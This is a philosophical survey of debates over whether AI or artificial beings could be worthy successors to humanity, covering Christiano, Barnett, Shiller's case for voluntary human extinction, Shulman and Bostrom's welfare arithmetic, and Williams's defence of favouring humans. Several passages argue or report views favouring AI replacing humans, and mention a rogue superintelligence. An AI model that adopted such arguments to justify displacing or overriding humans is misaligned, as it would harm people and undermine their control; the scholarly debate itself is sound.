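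Unlike Barnett, Christiano is interested mainly in what an AI would do with the universe, and he warns against confusing that question with whether we should care about the AI's welfare. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a later commentary, compares AIs to animals. Many people believe animals deserve moral consideration, but someone who worries about the suffering of tigers wouldn't put a tiger in charge of a village.

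Christiano suspects that people who trust AI successors picture them as children, when they could as easily picture them as companies. An automated PepsiCo could spread through the universe pursuing profit, or some strange remnant of that goal. Companies may also build AIs that are better than humans at seeming human, which would make anyone who refused to hand the universe over to them look heartless. Barnett replied in 2024 that even a profit-seeking AI might be conscious and enjoy its profits. Christiano thought a side effect was unlikely to produce much good if nobody was aiming for it.

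Still, he believes some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and his reason is the golden rule. He would be uneasy about the people of Earth wronging the people of Alpha Centauri, for much the same reasons he would object to one country wronging another. If an unaligned AI were like an alien civilisation, a decent "cosmic citizen" might hand over the world rather than risk extinction to keep it.

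He develops this into a thought experiment:

1. We simulate a planet like Earth, restarting as often as necessary, until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours.
2. We test whether its people are nice, meaning that they would hand their own world to a simulated civilisation instead of running a serious risk of extinction.
3. If they pass, we show them the real world and give them control of it.

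If every civilisation did this, each would give up its home and receive another inside somebody else's simulation, and none would have to take the 10% risk. Without the test, selfish civilisations could keep their own worlds and also collect new ones. A commenter added that the simulated people must be choosy about who gets their world, because a civilisation that would hand it to anyone might give it to a cruel one. Christiano also offers a selfish reason to take part, which is that we can't be sure we aren't inside such a simulation, with somebody watching to see whether we are nice.

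Christiano admits that the plan is impractical and "completely insane". He uses it to show that at least one kind of unaligned AI could be a good successor, in which case there are probably others, and it would be useful to know which. The simulated people would have none of our genes or culture. They would qualify because they treat others as they would want to be treated, so Christiano is applying a version of the value criterion that requires fairness but doesn't specify most other values. One reader objected that such an AI would be aligned. It wouldn't be aligned in Christiano's narrow sense, because it wouldn't be trying to do what we want, but it might well be ours by the value criterion.

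Christiano guessed that good successors could recover about 25% of the value we would otherwise lose by building unaligned AI, though he could imagine changing his estimate to zero or to more than 90%. He still strongly preferred an aligned AI, because it would let people keep thinking before they made an irreversible choice.

### By whose lights?

When a critic told Barnett that AIs would make the universe worse "by our lights", he asked who "our" referred to. If it means "my", as in Shah's model, then a future run by my neighbours may be poor too. If it means this generation's, then our great-grandchildren are also a threat, and Barnett suggests that people who worry about this should try to keep people now alive from dying. Shah replied that it would make more sense to spread your values than to preserve the people who currently hold them.

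"Our" could also mean the whole species, including everyone yet to be born. But nobody knows what future humans will value. If whatever they come to value counts as good by our standards, then even the repellent humans among the four imagined futures automatically pass the test. Barnett's charge fits this reading best, because under it successors qualify by being human, whatever they care about.

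Barnett's charge is less convincing against people who judge successors by their values. One commenter pointed out that many people who fear AI would be happy with a future of uploaded humans, who have no human genes. Barnett replied that these people were still favouring the species, in a wider sense that includes faithful digital copies. But Yudkowsky and Soares would also accept AIs not copied from humans, provided the AIs cared about the right things, and no sensible definition of the species includes such AIs.

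Barnett wants to judge the far future impartially, counting everyone's welfare equally. A critic objected that this also draws an arbitrary line, only "slightly further out", between beings with welfare and everything else. Barnett doesn't believe in objective moral truths and admits that utilitarianism is arbitrary from a neutral enough point of view. He says his argument is for people who already claim to be impartial. It therefore can't refute someone who openly favours humans, as the philosopher Bernard Williams did.

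Greenblatt's position is harder to classify. In his comments in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he appeals to what he would want after careful reflection, and he expects other thoughtful humans to reach similar conclusions. If they would, "my lights" and "our lights" mean nearly the same thing, and he can prefer humans because of what they are likely to conclude. He loses that reason if AIs would reach those conclusions too.

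Barnett follows the impartial view further than most of its supporters. He wrote in 2024 that if unaligned AIs could turn resources into welfare more efficiently than we do, utilitarians might prefer to build them even if humans died out as a result. He doesn't recommend building them, because he also cares about his family, his friends and the other people now alive, and doesn't claim to be impartial about them.

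## Shiller's argument for replacing humans with happier artificial beings

Unlike Barnett, Derek Shiller recommends building machines to take our place. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that once we can design artificial beings whose lives go much better than ours, we should arrange our own extinction and leave them the resources we would have used. Shiller doesn't want anyone to force people into this or kill them. Humans would have artificial children instead of natural ones, or each generation would be much smaller than the last. The final humans would grow old in the company of their "artificial progeny".

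The argument runs as follows:

1. We will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out our worst traits. Evolution shaped us to survive and reproduce, whether or not we were happy, so we age, want things we can't have and treat one another cruelly. Engineers need not copy any of this.
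3. If we can make the lives of future generations much better and it would cost us fairly little, we ought to do it, even if our choice changes who those generations are.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and they would support much better lives if they went to artificial beings instead of humans.
5. We should therefore let humanity die out and leave everything to them.

Shiller takes the claims about technology for granted and concentrates on the moral principle, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle.

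### The duty to improve the future

He defends it by comparing it with a choice most people already think is wrong, even though it may harm no one. Suppose a government can burn coal for another fifty years, for a small gain now and terrible heat in 2200. The decision will affect who meets whom and when they have children, so the people suffering in 2200 would never have existed under a cleaner policy. If their lives are still worth living, it is hard to say that the coal harmed them. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

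Shiller argues that we should then also accept a duty to make the future better when we can do so with little sacrifice. When our choices determine who will exist, no particular person's well-being goes up or down, so we can't reject this duty by saying that it is wrong to lower people's well-being but not wrong to fail to raise it. We are choosing between a population with better lives and one with worse lives, so a duty not to choose the worse is also a duty to choose the better. Besides, almost every large policy does both good and harm in the distant future, and if only the harm counted, we could hardly do anything.

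Shiller's argument therefore applies to more people than Barnett's, which addresses those who already count everyone's welfare equally. Shiller's assumes only that readers object to ruining the climate for a small gain.

Those readers could reply that we owe future people a decent life but not the best possible one, a response Shiller doesn't discuss. A child born into a ruined climate might not have a decent life, but plenty of ordinary human children do, even if an artificial child could be happier. On this view, though, we have no duty to choose an excellent life over a decent one even when the choice requires no sacrifice, and many parents would feel they had some reason to.

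Shiller says that replacing ourselves is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but he leaves open whether refusing would be wrong, and he allows that people may have a right to choose what kind of children to have. Someone who thinks we owe the future no more than decent lives could agree that replacing ourselves would be generous, and still decline.

### Struggle, repair and pandas

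One of the three objections Shiller answers is that our imperfections make our lives better, because a life without obstacles would have little depth. He accepts that obstacles can be good for us but thinks it very unlikely that humans have exactly the right amount of misery. We don't teach our children to mismanage money so that they will value solvency more. If artificial beings would benefit from struggle, their designers could include it, and could even make them neurotic and unlucky in love.

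Another objection is that we could improve humans instead. Shiller expects this to be harder than starting afresh, since nobody designed our bodies to be easy to repair. Even perfected humans would need food and a lot of space, so the same resources would support fewer of them than artificial beings.

The last objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as pandas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that artificial beings could differ from one another far more than humans do, and that a token number of humans would be enough to preserve the species. He adds that a large artificial population might let us return much of the Earth to its natural state. That supposed benefit conflicts with a footnote in which he finds it about as plausible that we should replace all animal life on Earth too, because wild animals suffer so much.

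Shiller knows that some readers will treat his conclusion as proof that one of his assumptions is false. He suggests that they could deny that artificial minds are possible or that we could recognise one, deny that we owe much to the future, or find something in humans that nothing else could replace. He considers naturalness, which artificial beings lack by definition, but thinks it would be arbitrary to make that our chief virtue. A different reply draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who argued for keeping valuable things themselves rather than just preserving the value they have.

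### Happy strangers

Shiller imagines artificial beings who fall in love, write novels about self-doubt and find mathematical theorems beautiful, but his argument doesn't require any of this. It depends only on how well their lives go, so they need to share our values only where doing so makes them happier. They should probably be kind, for instance, because cruel beings would make one another miserable.

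Shiller's argument doesn't require the artificial beings to descend from us either. He calls them our progeny, but we would have the same reason to build them if their design arrived by radio from another star. Of the four imagined futures, he would have to prefer the alien AIs to the like-minded ones if the alien AIs were noticeably happier. His argument is about whether the future would be good, and it leaves open whether the successors would be ours.

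How strange these beings might be depends on what well-being is. On one theory, your life goes well if you get what you want. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that an engineer could then create a mind whose wishes are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that there be at least fourteen stars, or that someone press a particular red button once. Some philosophers refuse to count such unreasonable preferences, but they then have to say which preferences are reasonable, and their answer could easily bring human values back in.

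### More welfare from the same energy

Shiller briefly mentions that artificial beings might need fewer resources than we do, an idea Shulman and Bostrom examine in detail. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary", a less pejorative term for what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a "utility monster". Nozick used the utility monster as an objection to utilitarianism, which seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could build something like it, and list nine ways to do so.

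Some of these concern cost. A digital mind (one that runs on a computer) doesn't need a house, a car or a doctor, and virtual goods are usually cheaper than physical ones. Others concern mood. We evolved stronger pains than pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. We also evolved to get bored, so pleasures fade when we repeat them. Engineers could give artificial beings pleasures that are as intense as the worst pains and don't fade. Yudkowsky thought the loss of boredom could ruin the future, but in Shiller's argument it is an advantage.

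Suppose we have enough energy to support 1,000 humans for a year. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy one human needs for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That is ten years of digital life for a twelfth of a year of human life, a ratio of 120 to 1, so our budget would support 120,000 digital minds. If a year of human life is worth 1 unit of well-being on average, and designed moods make a digital year worth 3, the totals are:

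- Humans: 1,000 × 1 = 1,000
- Digital minds: 120,000 × 3 = 360,000

The digital minds would get 360 times as much well-being as humans from the same energy. This supposes that future technology could run 120 digital minds on the energy one human uses. If each digital mind used as much energy as a human, they would get only 3 times as much well-being.

Digital minds could also think thousands of times faster than we do, but this would not raise the total by much, because running a mind twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware. If the same energy ran 120 minds at 1,000 times the speed, each would live through 1,000 years in one calendar year, and the total would still be 120,000 years. Speed matters more for the individual, since a rich digital mind, unlike a rich human, could buy itself centuries of extra life.

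Copying could make the minds use up the budget sooner. If their number doubled every month, a single mind could become more than 120,000 in seventeen months. A human population that doubled every twenty-five years would take 425 years to grow as much.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ideas: that each digital mind might benefit more than a human, and that there might be far more digital minds than humans. In the example above, each mind is only three times as happy as a human, and most of the difference in total welfare comes from how many minds there are. The distinction doesn't matter to Shiller, who could add up the welfare either way, but it may matter to people who think that many modest claims should not outweigh one person's very serious claim.

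### Leaving a sliver for humans

If digital minds are so efficient, a total utilitarian, who judges a future by the sum of well-being in it, would give them everything. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with giving everything to humans and with a compromise that gives digital minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. They estimate that the compromise is about 99.99% as good as the best option by a total utilitarian's standard, and may be more than 90% as good for ordinary humans as getting everything.

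The utilitarian figure is right if well-being rises in proportion to resources. With the numbers above, the compromise scores 0.9999 × 360 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 359.96 out of 360.

The human figure depends on how much people gain from being extremely rich, as did the acceptable risk of extinction in Chad Jones's model. Suppose the resources to divide are the Sun's whole output, about 20 trillion times the energy humans use now. A 0.01% share would still give humans two billion times what they use today. If well-being has a ceiling that people reach by that point, they lose nothing in the compromise. If instead every tenfold increase in energy adds the same amount of well-being, the whole Sun would give humans about 13.3 such increases and the 0.01% share would give them 9.3, which is 70% of the possible gain. For that share to give them 90%, the total would have to be about 10⁴⁰ times what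 humans use now.

| Who gets the resources | Value to a total utilitarian | Value to humans, if well-being has a ceiling | Value to humans, if each tenfold increase adds the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to humans | About 0.3% | 100% | 100% |
| All to digital minds | 100% | Humans die out | Humans die out |
| 99.99% to digital minds, 0.01% to humans | 99.99% | 100% | About 70% |

Even at 70%, the compromise is an excellent deal for humans, who would be unimaginably rich. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that everyone should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe. For eight billion people, that comes to 0.0008% of the total, less than a tenth of the sliver. They think there is a weaker but still plausible case for giving humanity about 10%, which a total utilitarian would count as losing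 about a tenth of everything.

The compromise weakens Shiller's case for extinction. Under his principle, we should make sacrifices that greatly improve the future, and taking the last 0.01% from humans would improve it by only about one part in ten thousand. A total utilitarian would still favor taking it, because one ten-thousandth of the Sun's output could support an enormous number of happy minds. But Shiller is mainly concerned with the Earth, where there is much less to share. At present levels of use, 0.01% of humanity's resources would support about 800,000 people, which is close to the token population he would allow anyway.

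The compromise would also be hard to sustain. If everyone received an equal basic income, the payments would shrink as digital minds multiplied, until humans could no longer live on them. If everyone had a vote, digital minds would soon control the government. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to protect humans and who will design later minds to want the same. They compare this to how societies support people and animals that are expensive to keep, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. Humans who hope to live alongside digital minds need them to have at least this desire to protect humans, though the successors Shiller describes need not care about us.

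### People, containers and the next replacement

Critics can accuse Shiller of treating people as containers for welfare, valuable only for the happiness they hold. But people matter as well as their happiness, so the birth of a happier stranger doesn't make up for someone's death. This is a powerful objection to killing people to make room for digital minds, but Shiller rules that out. The humans he wants to replace are future people, who would never be born.

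A version of the objection still applies to Shiller. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." If happiness matters because it is good for somebody, we have a reason to make existing people happier but no reason to create new people to increase total happiness. Taken strictly, the slogan also gives us no reason to protect future generations from climate change, so some people prefer a milder view that gives extra weight to those who already exist. Under that view, future humans would still have no more claim to exist than the digital minds would.

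The living have claims too, and many of them want children and grandchildren more than almost anything else. Shiller requires the burden on us to be "comparatively low". If he meant low compared with the benefit, even a miserable end for the last humans might be acceptable, because trillions of others could gain. He instead takes the milder view that extinction would have to happen in relative comfort. But people who long for a human child might take little comfort in an artificial one. Since Shiller would let them have human children, humanity would die out only if nearly everyone came to agree with him.

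The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that humans have a reason not to create such minds. Once they existed, a simple utilitarian would have us give them everything and let humanity perish if we were no longer useful. Agar's argument doesn't assume that they would matter less than we do.

Shiller's reasoning also applies to the successors. If engineers later designed even happier minds, the first digital minds ought to make way for them, and so on with each new design. Shiller could accept this, or say that the process would stop once lives were as good as they could be. But his gentle method of replacement works only on mortals. Humans die anyway, so our species could disappear without anyone's life being cut short. A digital mind might live indefinitely, in which case either it would keep resources that would make others happier or somebody would have to delete it.

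Shulman and Bostrom warn that economic pressure could produce vast numbers of very short lives, because a company could erase an old mind and immediately start a fully grown copy of the latest one. Shiller says designers could give artificial beings whatever lifespan is best for them, but a lifespan kept short to make way for the next model would serve someone else's interests.

The later designs might also have less and less of what Shiller admires, and the novels about self-doubt might disappear within the first few rounds. The most efficient choice would be huge numbers of tiny minds if happiness grew more slowly than the resources a mind needs, or a few gigantic minds if it grew faster. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a coincidence if minds of human size were best.

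### What experts expect of digital minds

Shiller's argument fails if artificial beings feel nothing. He calls doubts about whether they would feel anything very reasonable, especially the doubt that we could ever know. But he warns his opponents against relying on these doubts, since a better understanding of minds might remove them and leave the moral argument unanswered.

The best available figures on expert opinion come from *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025). In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people, most of them researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, philosophers and other academics, along with seven professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system with the capacity for subjective experience, and asked participants to consider only those with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. People who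 think digital minds are likely or important were probably more willing to take part, so the estimates may be too high.

| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is it that digital minds are possible in principle? | 90% |
| How likely is it that digital minds will ever be created? | 73% |
| How many years after the first one will their combined capacity for welfare match that of one billion humans?* | 5 years |
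| Will their welfare ten years after the first one be negative or positive overall, from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive)?* | 5 |
| How much of their welfare by then will come from minds with over 1,000 times a typical human's capacity?* | 7.5% |

*For these questions, participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040.

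The answers give much more support to Shiller's assumption that digital minds are possible than to his assumption that their lives would be excellent. A score of 5 is only slightly positive, and about a fifth of those who answered expected overall welfare to be negative. Some feared that training would involve suffering, or that developers would care about usefulness and neglect happiness. Shiller imagines beings designed for their own good, but the median estimate was that companies would produce 65% of digital minds, and a company would usually design them for its customers.

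Caviola and Saad's low figure for individual minds with over 1,000 times our capacity for welfare doesn't count against the energy example. Minds that use little energy could together produce far more welfare than humans even if none of them was much happier than we are.

Uncertainty about consciousness may also be less of an obstacle than it seems. If digital minds would produce 360 times as much well-being as humans when conscious, and none otherwise, their expected total is higher even if the chance that they are conscious is only 1%. But if we have misunderstood consciousness, probably every mind of the same design will lack it, and nobody will be left to notice. Someone who maximises expected welfare would accept that gamble, but most people would not stake all the happiness in the world on a 1% chance. The compromise provides some protection here too, because humans will still exist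 if the machines turn out to feel nothing.

### Successors as insurance

Lavazza and Vilaça want AI successors for nearly the opposite reason to Shiller's. They think humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value, and that if there is nobody else in the universe, our extinction might end everything valuable in it. They would therefore use artificial successors only if humanity were facing extinction anyway, perhaps from runaway climate change or an incurable virus. Since a nuclear war would leave no time to build any, people might also keep some ready.

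Unlike Shiller, they care a great deal about what the successors value. They want the successors to be rational, unwilling to hurt others and able to appreciate what humans appreciate. A successor could even continue a particular person's life, using a large store of that person's memories in the form of stories, images and sounds.

These successors would probably not be conscious, and Lavazza and Vilaça admit that they would preserve only part of our value, but argue that this is still better than nothing. The machines might treat one another well even without moral feelings. They might also one day restart life from chemicals, or speed up the evolution of simple organisms, until conscious beings like us existed again.

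Alexandre Erler, replying in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, worries that this accepts extinction too readily, when the same effort could go into preventing it. He grants that having no plan for the worst case would be irresponsible, but he thinks this plan works badly if AI itself is the threat. A rogue superintelligence would probably want the computers the successors needed. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors might be strong enough to stop it, but Erler points out that a network that strong should also be able to save the humans.

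They also suggest that the rogue AI might be an acceptable heir, a "super-successor" that humans had made and educated. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother but had both good and bad descendants. Erler finds this unlikely. In the usual scenarios, the machine isn't conscious and pursues a goal we gave it, but in a way we never intended, such as giving everyone cancer to find a cure sooner.

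Whether the insurance is worth buying depends largely on how much the successors' existence would be worth. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 10%, and the same money could either reduce it to 9% or guarantee successors if extinction happens. Prevention saves 1% of the value of a human future. Insurance secures 10% of the value of the successors' future, so it is better only if their future is worth more than a tenth as much as ours. Erler doubts that unconscious successors would be worth much. He asks us to imagine a world full of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, making ever greater advances in science and culture that nobody experiences.

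He thinks the proposal would be much stronger if the successors were conscious, and takes this as a reason to study how to build conscious AI and how to test for consciousness. But if people ever had conscious, very happy successors ready in case of disaster, they would also have what Shiller's argument requires, and Shiller would ask why they should wait for a disaster.

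## Williams's aliens and the defence of preferring one's own kind

*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) describes an argument about AI between Elon Musk and Larry Page, then chief executive of Google, at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Page expected humans to merge with intelligent machines, and many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources until the best won. Musk thought the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life forms of the future.

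Musk repeated the story in court on 28 April 2026, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding mission as a nonprofit. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he testified, as quoted in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports his testimony that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived. This is Musk's account of a private conversation, and it suited his case. His biographer Walter Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013.

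Page's insult, whatever its exact wording, compares favouring humans to racism, much as Barnett's charge against supporters of delay does. Musk reportedly answered that yes, he was "pro-human", which was admitting to a prejudice if the comparison is fair.

### "It's a human being"

In *The Human Prejudice*, published after his death, Bernard Williams (2006) argues that the comparison is unfair. He first considers the complaint that people who favour humans must think we matter more to the universe than other creatures do. Williams thinks nothing matters to the universe, because there is no cosmic point of view from which to rank species. Human lives are still important to us, just as a garden can be important to the man who tends it without mattering to the universe.

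A more serious complaint is that we have no reason for the preference. "Because he's white" is no reason to give a man a job, so it is unclear why "because it's a human being" should be a reason to save a life. Williams replies that when people hear there are human beings in a burning building, they send all the help they can, without asking how clever or self-aware those inside are.

Williams also thinks racism has worked differently from the preference for humans. Racists have seldom offered race alone as a reason. They either discriminated without explanation or, when pressed for a reason, made false claims about intelligence and character. People who favour humans do it openly and rarely add a further reason, and when they do, it doesn't help much. Only humans have literature and advanced technology, but this hardly explains why we may eat other animals and not one another. If spectacular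 achievements were what counted, the astonishing variety of forms that insects have evolved would count too, yet we kill insects with insecticide. Someone who replies that culture matters more than this variety is again expressing a human preference.

Williams uses the same argument against the philosopher Peter Singer, who would replace "human being" with "person", meaning roughly a being that is aware of itself as existing over time. Williams asks why self-awareness should count if being human does not. If it counts because we care about it, we care about human beings too. If the world is simply better for containing self-aware creatures, someone has to explain from whose point of view it is better.

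As a utilitarian, Singer would answer that what ultimately matters is how well or badly lives go. Utilitarians often explain this with an imaginary observer who knows about everyone's experiences and gives them equal weight. Williams thinks that taking on all the suffering in the world, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on that experience would destroy the planet if they could.

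Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu objected in 2009 that Williams had left out happiness, which the observer would also feel. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by comparing the observer to Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who refuses to create a happy world if doing so requires torturing one child to death. Grau thinks a decent person who felt all the world's pain would find little consolation in its joys.

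That may be true of a decent person, but it doesn't show that impartiality is wrong. A nurse in a crowded emergency department would collapse if she felt every patient's pain, yet she can still treat the sickest first, whoever they are. Williams is more convincing when he says that we cannot care equally about all suffering and stay sane. Some partiality is therefore unavoidable, but that doesn't settle whether we should favour our own species.

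### Which side are you on?

With other animals, Williams says, the only question is how we should treat them, because they can't argue with us. He ends the essay by imagining visitors from space who can. If they have come to eat us, he thinks it would be crazy to debate their rights, and we should simply fight. He then makes the visitors harder to refuse:

- They are kind but disgusting, with what look like worms seething on their faces. They want to live with us, rather closely, and to make the world more disgusting by our standards.
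- They look fine, and they are benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that strong attachment to one's species causes trouble, so they will painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our culture.
- They know our history, are fair-minded and far-sighted, and conclude that our prejudices are incurable. This part of the universe will never improve until somebody removes us.

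Williams expects humans to divide into resisters and collaborators, with the collaborators appealing to moral principles they share with the aliens. He doesn't claim these principles would force the collaborators to accept their own removal, but he can't see how they could be sure that any reluctance they felt was not one more self-serving prejudice. He writes that the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

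The resisters appeal to loyalty to their species. Williams thinks we already rely on this loyalty whenever we give someone special consideration for being human. We have never had to make it explicit, because no other creature on Earth could appeal to loyalty to its own species in return.

The aliens would do well on the value criterion, at least on its looser readings, because they are kind and fair and reason from principles that many humans accept. They might live by those principles better than we do. Someone who judged successors only by their values would have trouble explaining why the resisters were right.

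In his 2009 reply, which Grau quotes, Singer answers Williams's question with "I'm on the side that does what is right." He finds it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could see no alternative to removing our species. But if removing us really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks we should reject the tribal instinct to resist.

Singer's answer is consistent, and it sounds less shocking once one notices how heavily it depends on its "if". People facing real aliens could not check that the condition held. The aliens telling them there was no alternative would also be left in charge of the planet, so even someone who accepted Singer's principle could reasonably distrust that verdict and fight.

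### What we might owe the gods

Savulescu asks in the subtitle of his 2009 reply what we would owe "the gods", meaning humans or other beings with abilities far beyond ours. He thinks moral status comes in degrees and depends on the capacities that make someone a person, so smarter beings have a stronger right to live. He concludes that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives rather than continue the human line, which brings him close to Shiller's view.

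Savulescu allows humans to resist beings who want to kill them for the sake of a better world, but he justifies this by self-interest. A soldier may have a duty to die for his country and still have most reason to desert. But a mother hiding her children from the aliens would hardly see herself as a deserter. Grau objects that the appeal to self-interest changes the subject, because Williams asked whether resistance could be morally right.

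Savulescu also argues that species membership is arbitrary, since it depends on who can interbreed with whom or on the structure of chromosomes. If we discovered that half the people around us were made of silicon instead of carbon, we probably wouldn't mind much, which he takes to show that species is not what we care about. Grau replies that it shows only that we don't care about the biologist's category. In ordinary life people use an older and richer idea of a fellow human being, and the silicon neighbours would still fit it. Patrone (2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* and, as Grau notes, she too denies that Williams relied on a simple biological concept.

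This answers the charge that Williams cares about chromosomes, but it makes the kind criterion much less strict. If silicon people count as human because they have lived among us as neighbours, colleagues and friends, then being human depends partly on sharing a life with us. The like-minded AIs among the four imagined futures might one day share enough of our life to count as human too.

### Whether the argument would excuse loyalty to a race

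Savulescu objects that racists could stop inventing facts about intelligence and simply say "he's one of us", as Williams does about humans. Grau answers that Williams was describing how prejudices like racism have usually worked, not how they must work. Williams himself admits that this difference from racism doesn't prove that favouring humans is innocent. But he still needs a way to condemn a candid racist. Most people would condemn a landlord who let flats only to people of his own race, even if he honestly said that he just preferred his own kind and didn't think anyone else inferior.

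Williams mentions another difference: the victims of racism can speak for themselves. A white man who thinks the only question is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because "they" have views on the matter. This separates racism from our attitude to cows, but not from hostility to aliens or to AIs that can argue for their own interests, which are the cases that matter for succession. Williams anticipates this, and says that anyone who thought the aliens' arrival raised only the question of how to treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem.

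He compares the resisters to Basque separatists defending their culture, and notes that people tend to approve of loyalty in threatened groups and distrust it in dominant ones. He calls the reason for this a good question but doesn't answer it. One plausible reason is that we judge loyalty by what people do with it. Basque parents who want their grandchildren to speak Basque wrong nobody, but a mob that drove out every Spanish speaker would wrong many people. By this standard, humans could defend themselves against stronger beings who wanted to remove them, but could not use loyalty to excuse mistreating conscious AIs in their power.

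Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, look for a firmer basis for partiality towards humans in the ethics of relationships. If your brother is drowning on one side of a pier and two strangers on the other, you may save your brother. But shared race would not justify saving one person instead of two. The philosopher John Cottingham explains the difference by what helps people flourish. Almost any good life includes favouring one's family, whereas societies do better without racial favouritism. Pugh and colleagues worry that this explanation would make racism acceptable if it ever helped people flourish. They suggest that a relationship must be valuable in itself to justify partiality.

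To test whether being human is such a relationship, they alter Williams's burning building case. First they put a permanently unconscious human in one room and a kind extraterrestrial, who is a person in every sense, in another. They think we must save the extraterrestrial. This suggests that in Williams's original case we rush to help mainly because the people inside are persons. Then they replace the unconscious human with an ordinary one, and it seems permissible to choose the human, although the two have equal claims as persons.

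Pugh and colleagues suggest that shared history could explain this. Only other humans took part in the biological and cultural history in which our species developed its distinctive abilities. But they think this history gives us only a weak reason to favour humans, which applies once we have met our duties to every person, human or not. They also admit that partiality for humanity may turn out to be speciesism.

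Races and nations have shared histories too, so history alone can't explain what is wrong with the landlord. The limit they set explains more, because it stops any loyalty from cancelling what we owe to outsiders. But a preference that mostly breaks ties is a weak objection to Shiller's case for replacement.

### Preferring a species as one prefers a family

In 2025 Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, explained why she is not a successionist in terms much like Williams's. She agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans. She opposes replacement because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She would not have her relatives killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. (Cohen's argument for keeping valuable things supports a similar refusal.)

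Panickssery doesn't think her preference binds anyone else. She says it would be odd to tell other people to prefer her family to their own. She hopes that people can agree on a right to prefer their own families, and she expects most people to want their species to continue.

The comparison with a family is not exact, since people love their relatives partly because they know them, and no one will ever meet most of the other eight billion humans. But my loyalty to my children may put me in competition with you, whereas everyone can want humanity to continue without harming any other human. A preference for humanity would lose this advantage if there were conscious AIs who preferred their own kind, because it could then put humans in competition with them.

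One of her commenters, echoing Narveson's slogan, argued that deciding not to create such AIs wrongs nobody. This is a better reply to the comparison with racism than most of Williams's, because racism wrongs people who already exist. Even a government that kept future people from existing, by stopping one race from having children, would wrong the living people who wanted those children. Another commenter rejected the argument because he was very glad to exist and thought that similar beings would be glad too.

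Panickssery accepts extremely gradual improvement of humanity, in which each generation comes from the one before and endorses the next. She has no complaint about apes evolving into humans. But suppose the apes had raised llamas for meat, and the llamas had become very intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilised the apes and taken over the planet. She would call that replacement, however admirable the llamas were.

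If a computer could faithfully copy her and her family and run their future evolution at enormous speed, she might accept the resulting descendants. Everyone along the way would have to live a full life, because she values her children for themselves and not for the grandchildren they may produce. She might even agree to edit her own genes one at a time until she became her own remote descendant, if she could reflect on every step. She is therefore closer to the lineage criterion than to the kind criterion. She could count the drifted uploads as hers if they had endorsed each change, but not the like-minded AIs, however benevolent they were.

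One commenter used his own life to illustrate a difficulty with her condition that each generation endorse the next. Between 2010 and 2025 he changed in ways that would have horrified his younger self, who fought the changes for months, but he now fully approves of them. If approval afterwards is enough, almost any change will meet the condition, as Carlsmith pointed out about Hanson's ancient Greeks, but requiring approval beforehand would rule out much of ordinary growing up.

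Another commenter objected to her appeal to biology. He said he had a hardwired wish to hurt people who opposed him, and he worked hard to suppress it. Someone replied that aggression gets in the way of other things we want, whereas love of one's kind need not. The commenter answered that love of one's kind can get in the way too, because he also wants happiness in all its forms, and a world kept for humans would have less room for other happy minds. Panickssery could accept all this and still put humans first. Biology explains why she has the preference, but she still has to decide whether to act on it.

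Panickssery was also asked what she means by "my kind". If she means DNA, it is unclear what she should think if her grandchildren adopted a friendly alien. One commenter told her that anyone content to be replaced by their grandchildren was already a successionist of a sort, and that only the terms were in dispute. A sympathetic reader said that his own kind included the people he loved, his friends, and those who love a certain enlightenment morality. An AI could love that morality, and plenty of humans don't, so this reader had largely adopted the value criterion. Panickssery can avoid doing the same only if she holds that descent matters in itself. She allows that if extinction were almost inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor.

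### The alien fleet

Scott Alexander (2024), in *Should The Future Be Human?*, starts from the disagreement between Page and Musk and says he could take either side, depending on what the AIs were like. In his optimistic story, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, have art, philosophy and political squabbles, and remember us fondly. In his pessimistic story, an unconscious machine turns everything into paperclips, including all records of human history.

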